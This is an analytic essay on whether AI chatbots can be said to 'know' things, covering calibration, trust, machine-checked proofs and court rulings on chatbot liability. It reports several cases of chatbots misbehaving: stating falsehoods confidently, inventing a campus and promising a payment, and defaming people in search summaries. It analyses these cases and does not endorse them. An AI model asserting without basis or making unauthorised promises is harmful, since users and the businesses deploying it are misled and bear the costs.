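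For the second challenge, Muhammad asked Claude whether its view should change if long-term studies had found that AI companions significantly increased social withdrawal and worsened mental health. Claude agreed that the finding would create "significant tension" with what it had said and would directly contradict the benefits it had claimed. It added that governments do ban some dangerous products, and that a ban would be more defensible if the harm were severe and widespread with no benefits to offset it. It also raised questions such as whether better design could reduce the harm and whether a ban would create a black market.

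Muhammad concludes that Claude described a revision without making one. Claude never said that its earlier claim about comfort was false, and it kept writing "if the data showed". In Muhammad's view, this caution let Claude describe how its claim might be defeated without accepting the evidence that would defeat it, so the reader had to make any real update.

This is too harsh on the conditional answer. Muhammad had not produced any studies, only asked Claude to suppose that they existed. A pharmacist who is asked what she would recommend if ibuprofen turned out to be harmless with lithium can say that she would stop warning patients about the combination, but she shouldn't say that her present warning is false. "If the harm is severe and widespread, a ban may be justified" is also a commitment, and anyone who later showed Claude such evidence in the same conversation could hold it to that.

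The finding also conflicts with Claude's first reply less sharply than Muhammad suggests. Companions could comfort many people in the evening and still leave them more withdrawn a year later, as alcohol can. Claude could keep the claim about comfort and, without contradicting itself, give up the assumption that comfort is good for people in the long run. Saying so would have made the reply clearer, and Muhammad is right that it leaves uncertain which parts of the original position Claude still holds. A fairer test would show the model a real study that contradicts something it has said, then ask a further question whose answer depends on whether it has given up the claim.

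Muhammad considers the objection that people would respond to these prompts with much the same hedges and vague concessions. Muhammad replies that a person belongs to a practice in which others can later remind her of what she said and hold her to the revision, whereas nothing binds Claude to its earlier replies. That may be true, but Muhammad would have known it before the conversation began. If this is what separates Claude from a hedging human, the three replies add little to the case against Claude, and Muhammad would have reached the same verdict even if Claude had revised its view perfectly.

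## What each reading requires when judging understanding and reliability

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let patients ask a chatbot about their medicines. On the descriptive reading, it needs facts about the chatbot, such as how often its answers are right, whether its confidence matches its accuracy and, if the maker gives access, what happens inside the network. On the status reading, the hospital needs these facts too, because a good record can entitle people to rely on a claim. It must also ask what entitles a patient to act on an answer, whether patients can challenge one, and who has to put things right when one is wrong.

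### What an evaluator has to find out

An accuracy test is the simplest part of a descriptive evaluation. In *Do large language models know basic facts about journal articles?*, Thelwall (2026) took "know" to mean being able to answer simple questions about a paper without searching the web. Thelwall asked ChatGPT 4o-mini four questions about each of 64,055 articles, and tested other models on highly cited articles and uncited ones. Thelwall did not ask the models to defend their answers.

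A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Its users can then tell which answers to check. An evaluator with access to the model's activations could also train a probe to distinguish answers the model recalls from answers it guesses.

Rowe's *Epistemic accountability* offers something like a checklist for the status reading. A student can ask a teacher to justify a claim, and the teacher must defend it or take it back. People can also trace a claim to its evidence and judge a source by its track record. Rowe thinks generative AI lacks these safeguards, but this is too sweeping. A hospital can compile a track record for a chatbot, and patients can look up the passage when a product quotes its reference work. When challenged, some models check their work, while others give way. It therefore seems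 better to apply Rowe's checklist to each product than to judge the whole technology at once.

An evaluator might also ask whether a chatbot claims more than it has a right to. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) proposes measuring this with separate scores for how strongly a text states a claim and how well it supports that claim. Drawing on Brandom, the paper explains that the gap matters because readers who take an overstated claim as settled will use it as a premise in their own reasoning. A chatbot that said "Ibuprofen always doubles lithium levels" would be overstating a sound warning.

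*The Polite Liar* (2025) gives an extreme case, a model that says "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. If the meeting is at three, the answer passes an accuracy test. Someone checking for entitlement would still object, because the model had no basis for the answer. The lithium warning has a better basis, since the model's training text contained the information.

Even counting errors can require an evaluator to keep track of commitments. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) deals with an automatic judge that looked for contradictions in systems where several language models work together. Suppose one model writes, "The dosing agent recommends ibuprofen for this patient, which is wrong because he takes lithium." The model is reporting another model's bad advice, not giving it. The judge counted such reports as hallucinations,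 and so blamed the model that had caught the mistake. To score these reports correctly, a judge has to separate what a speaker asserts from what it attributes to someone else, as a scorekeeper does in Brandom's game.

Poibeau is concerned with claims that are false or unstable even though their words refer to things, and adds the question of "epistemic accountability". In *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea similarly separates three questions about a model's sentence: whether it refers to the world, whether the model can tell if it has succeeded, and whether anyone can make the system that produced it answer for its failures.

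Poibeau's concern with unstable claims applies directly to testing. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of a set of questions right, and 95% again when the evaluator rewords them. It may have missed the same 5% both times or a different 5%, so the share it gets right in both wordings could be anything from 90% to 95%. Accuracy on one wording doesn't show where in that range the chatbot falls. Judging accountability also requires checking whether anyone withdraws the wrong answers once they are found.

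### Understanding as a capacity and as a mastery of reasons

On the descriptive reading, understanding drug interactions is a measurable capacity. An evaluator could write two hundred new cases, using brand names and unusual combinations so that the model cannot simply repeat its training text, and count the model's correct answers.

The status reading suggests a test more like an oral examination. The examiner asks a trainee pharmacist why ibuprofen matters to a patient on lithium, and she says that the kidneys clear less lithium. He asks what would happen if the doctor had lowered the patient's lithium dose to allow for the ibuprofen and the patient then stopped taking it. The trainee should see that the patient's lithium level might fall too low. If she says it would stay the same, she has to explain how that fits with her first answer or withdraw one of them.

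The correct answer to each question in the written test is fixed in advance, but what the trainee ought to say next in the oral examination also depends on what she has already said. Both kinds of understanding can be measured, since the examiner could give her a mark for the oral examination too.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind, called epistemic stability. When a model asserts one thing, it takes on obligations about others. Negative obligations rule out certain answers, while positive ones require a particular answer. For example, a model that has named Paris in one answer may be bound not to name Portugal or Venezuela in the next. A model can have a negative obligation without a positive one. If a chatbot says that a cold remedy contains no ibuprofen, it must not list ibuprofen among the ingredients,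 but nothing follows about what the remedy does contain.

These obligations can lapse when the context changes. A model isn't bound by a sarcastic remark when it later speaks seriously, or by a claim about ordinary geometry when the subject is hyperbolic geometry, so the evaluator must judge whether the model was still making the same kind of claim. A model can also be highly stable and still wrong about everything, so the evaluator should raise objections too, some good and some bad.

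A model can have a capacity that no one uses, but mastery of reasons has to be available when someone asks for them. If the hospital only prints the model's warnings on discharge sheets, patients can't question the model about them, however well it did on the written test.

### A thousand drug questions

The following figures are invented. The hospital asks its chatbot 1,000 questions about pairs of drugs, most of them pairs that doctors often prescribe together.

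| Pairs of drugs | Questions | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 891 | 9 | 99% |
| Rare | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 951 | 49 | 95.1% |

A split in this direction would not be surprising, because language models have difficulty learning facts that seldom appear in their training data, as Bocconi University notes. Rare pairs make up a tenth of the questions and produce about four fifths of the errors. The chatbot's overall accuracy also depends on the mix of questions, so on a specialist ward where half the questions concerned rare pairs, it would be right only 79.5% of the time.

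Calibration can hide the split too. If the chatbot reported 95.1% confidence in every answer, its confidence would match its accuracy on the test as a whole, but it would be slightly too cautious about common pairs and far too confident about rare ones. A stricter measure, the Brier score, exposes this. It is the average squared gap between the confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better:

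same confidence throughout: 0.951 × 0.049 ≈ 0.047

99% for common pairs, 60% for rare: 0.9 × (0.99 × 0.01) + 0.1 × (0.60 × 0.40) ≈ 0.033

Suppose someone at the hospital tells a patient, "It knows drug interactions." The patient will take this as permission to act on whatever the chatbot tells her. If she asks about ibuprofen and lithium, a common pair, she will probably come to no harm. If she asks about a rare pair, the answer has a two in five chance of being wrong. She doesn't know which pairs are rare, and the chatbot's answers may all sound equally sure. Telling her that it is 95.1% accurate would be true but would mislead her in much the same way.

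A pharmacist who has seen the table can take the same sentence as shorthand for "It knows the common ones." She relies on the chatbot for the common pairs and looks up the rest. If her reference work is always right, a hundred lookups remove forty errors and leave nine in a thousand. Removing those nine would take another nine hundred lookups, a hundred for each error. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much harm the errors could cause, which the table does not show.

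The pharmacist and the patient use the same chatbot, with the same record, but the pharmacist is entitled to rely on more of its answers because she knows where it fails. The hospital could give the patient a similar entitlement by having the chatbot decline questions about rare pairs and refer her to a pharmacist. It would then answer only 900 of the questions, but she could rely on any answer she got about as safely as the pharmacist can. The hospital would still have to choose where to draw the line between common and rare pairs, which is a practical form of the reference-class problem.

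### Craig's good informants

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), the British philosopher Edward Craig asked what the concept of knowledge is for. He imagined a simple community whose members need true beliefs and can often get them most easily from one another. Someone on the ground who wants to know whether a tiger is coming would do well to ask a man up a tree. She needs an informant who is likely to be right about this, whom she can recognise as likely to be right, and who will tell her. Craig proposed that the concept of knowledge developed from the need to pick out such people.

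People recommend informants to each other, and the listener may have more at stake than the person recommending, or be worse at spotting a bad answer. According to Craig, this pushes a community towards a version of the concept that suits many inquirers rather than just one. Its members can eventually say that the man in the tree knows about the tiger even if nobody has noticed him there.

Craig's account partly supports each reading. People call someone a knower to mark him as a source others may use, but they mark him because of a fact about where he is and what he can see. Craig was explaining what the concept is for rather than defining it, so his account does not settle whether "knows" describes that fact or gives him that standing.

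It does explain what went wrong when the hospital spoke to its patient. The chatbot is right about sixty of the hundred rare pairs, but the patient can't tell which sixty, so for her it isn't a good informant about any of them. The pharmacist has some indication of when to rely on it, because she can see whether a pair is on the common list. The hospital's sentence was a recommendation to everybody, so it should have suited the listener least able to spot a mistake.

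Craig also distinguished informants from mere sources of information. Tree rings are a source of information about a tree's age, and a man who walks in dripping wet is one about the weather, even if he says nothing. An informant tells people things, and a good one can see why they are asking and add what they need. A chatbot that says "Avoid ibuprofen, and ask your pharmacist which painkiller would be safer" looks like an informant in this respect. But the people in Craig's imaginary community didn't have to decide what to say about machines that answer questions, so the original purpose of the concept of knowledge is limited evidence about how to extend it.

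### Relying on an instrument and trusting a speaker

People can rely on a thing without trusting it, and only trust leaves them open to betrayal. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), gave the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular walks as a clock. If Kant had slept late one day, they would have been wrong about the time and might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

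We can rely on the laboratory machine that measures lithium levels because technicians test it with samples of known concentration. If it drifts, they adjust it without blaming it. The patient trusts her pharmacist in a different way. She has no statistics about the pharmacist's advice, but the pharmacist has told her that the remedy is safe, and if she was careless, she will have to explain herself and could lose her licence. Compared with a reading from a well-tested instrument, the pharmacist's word gives the patient someone to hold accountable but less evidence of accuracy.

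A chatbot speaks like the pharmacist, but people check it more the way they check the machine. In *Large Language Epistemology*, humbleknowledge compares language models with textbooks, which we trust because we trust their authors, and with people, whom we trust if they know what they are talking about. humbleknowledge concludes that models fit neither case neatly, and doubts that they have beliefs, because they give way when challenged, though some models do this more than others. The point about books is stronger. Nobody wrote the chatbot's answer the way an author writes a page, so a reader cannot trust the answer by trusting its author.

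The company is the closest thing to an author or publisher. But a medical publisher has an editor read the page about lithium before selling the book, while the company has probably never seen the answer this patient received. The patient can sensibly trust the company, or the hospital, to have tested the product and to act on complaints. That gives her a reason to rely on the answer without trusting the chatbot itself. If the answer misleads her, she may feel betrayed by the chatbot, but the people who told her it was safe to use should explain what happened.

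### Proofs that a program has checked

A reader is sometimes entitled to a claim without knowing anything about its source. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

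Lean accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and theorems already proved. This check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. If the proof passes, readers are entitled to accept the theorem whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, even if the author found it by luck, and whether or not the author knows anything.

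Readers still have to check that the formal theorem is the one they care about. A slip in a definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. They should also check that the proof adds no convenient axioms. This takes some expertise, but reading the definitions and the final statement is usually much less work than reading the whole proof.

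A manuscript with no machine-checked proof does not by itself entitle anyone to accept its result. An expert could gain that entitlement by working through the argument. Someone could also check a sample of results and, if they held up, treat the rest as probably sound, though the results that nobody has formalised may be harder. Mathematicians do not normally count a theorem as proved just because its author has an excellent record.

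A human mathematician's unchecked proof is in the same position at first. But her colleagues can ask her to justify a doubtful step, and she must repair it or withdraw the result. Outside readers cannot question an unreleased model, so they have to take their objections to OpenAI or fix the step themselves. The title of *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) would serve as a rule for such cases, meaning that a machine should not state something flatly in public without a certificate to back it. The paper names its constraint after the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement is true only if someone has proved it.

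The rule would be hard to apply to drug interactions, because no program can derive the effects of ibuprofen from axioms. The closest thing to a certificate is a citation to Medsafe, and the patient then relies on Medsafe's standing as a regulator and on the chatbot to have quoted it correctly.

### Who answers for a system's statements

Courts have begun to decide who is responsible when an AI system gives false information. The best-known decision is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim from British Columbia. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the airline did not allow claims after travel, as a page linked in the reply explained.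 Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but did not get a refund.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called the argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care and that the customer, Moffatt, had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, since customers have no reason to think one part of a website is more accurate than another. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

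The tribunal therefore decided who was responsible for the chatbot's claim, and why it was reasonable to rely on that claim, without asking what the chatbot knew or believed. The tribunal did not know what kind of chatbot it was, because Air Canada provided no information about it. Sookman (2024) describes the decision as a small step from earlier law about automated tools, and National Magazine expresses doubt that a small claims court will set the rules on AI and corporate liability.

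#### Whose knowledge counts

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to ask what somebody knew. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform. In April 2017, a fault in its systems forced two customers to buy ether, and B2C2's trading software sold it to them for about 10 bitcoin per ether, far above the market price. B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen, had set this price for times when the platform had few or no other orders. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

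Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake. Under Singapore law, a mistake could undo a contract if the other side knew of it, but nobody at B2C2 had known the trades were happening. The majority held that when deterministic programs make a contract, a court should examine what the programmer knew, from the time of programming until the contract was made. Boonen had set the price mainly to protect his firm and had not foreseen the fault, so the defence failed and Quoine was liable for breaking its contract. The majority also thought the buyers had been mistaken about how the platform would work, not about the terms of the trade. B2C2 lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

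Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, writing about the trial on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019), had objected that a programmer cannot know of a future mistake. The majority replied that the programmer need only have known, or had reason to know, that the other side would accept such an offer only by mistake, and have intended to take advantage of that mistake. In his dissent, Lord Mance asked instead what Boonen would have thought if he had known what was happening. The answer seemed clear, because Boonen emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords" and would have let Quoine undo the trades.

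The law the judges applied recognises two kinds of knowledge, which resemble the two readings. Someone has actual knowledge if she was aware of something, although a court may have to infer this from her circumstances. She has constructive knowledge if a reasonable person in her position would have been aware of it, even if nobody can show that she was. A court that finds constructive knowledge openly assigns her a standing. But constructive knowledge has a separate name because the law treats actual knowledge as a fact about what she had in mind.

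The majority's rule would be hard to apply to a language model. If a chatbot tells a patient that ibuprofen is safe with lithium, no programmer chose those words, and the programmers may know nothing about either drug. Making the model deterministic by always having it pick the most probable token wouldn't help, because the court looked to Boonen as the person who had decided on the price, not merely as the author of a predictable program. The rule is more useful in counting what people learn later. A company that heard from pharmacists about the bad advice and left the chatbot running would know about it in the ordinary sense.

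The trial judge expected the law to develop where a computer "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". SCL (2020) quotes the UK Supreme Court's remark that judges who can identify a corporation's governing mind will no doubt be able to do the same for robots. For a corporation, though, they look for a person whose knowledge counts as the company's, and a language model may have no such person.

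#### Later rulings

A Chinese court considered whether a chatbot's promise could bind its developer. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. City News Service reports that when he objected, it said it would pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there and lost. Sixth Tone reports that the court held that an AI system cannot make legally binding expressions of intent and that the developer had not authorised this one to speak on its behalf. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) dates the judgment to 29 December 2025, while Gowling WLG places it in January 2026 and adds that neither side appealed.

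The results in Moffatt's and Liang's cases are compatible because the cases differ. Moffatt relied on an airline's chatbot for the airline's own rules, while Liang asked a general assistant about somebody else's university. Liang also tried to enforce a promise that no employee had made. According to Gowling WLG, Chinese courts hold a provider liable for such errors only if it was at fault.

German courts have disagreed about whether an AI-generated search summary is the search company's own content. In May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for summaries that linked two publishers to fraud. Teknofilo's *Google recibe un duro golpe legal* explains that the accusations appeared in none of the linked pages, so the court treated them as Google's own content. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* reports that Google announced an appeal but then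 settled. In June a Berlin court hearing a trademark dispute instead treated the summaries as a new format for search results. The summary in that case had repeated other sites accurately, which may explain part of the disagreement.

On 24 September 2026 a court in Aachen followed the Munich court. When asked why a doctor had left his post, Google's AI Mode had described a serious criminal allegation and court proceedings. The proceedings were real but involved another former professor. The court ordered Google to stop without hearing its side, and Google can still challenge the order. A test that checked each fact separately might have found nothing wrong with parts of the answer, because the error was in attributing the facts to the wrong person.

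These cases all began with someone who had suffered a particular loss or insult. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, consider a broader duty on providers. They are concerned with "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers whose small inaccuracies may each do little damage but degrade shared knowledge as they accumulate.

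A Delaware case raises the question of whether a court can rely on what an AI system says about itself. Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator, alleges that Google's AI falsely accused him of crimes including sexual assault. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) reports his further allegation that the AI admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could not call its AI unreliable and then rely on its admission. On 24 July 2026 the judge let the case proceed without deciding whether the admission was true, because at that stage she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour. Starbuck's position is consistent, since an unreliable source can be right about some things. But the AI's statement is poor evidence for a figure it may have invented, and Google's records would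 be a much better source.
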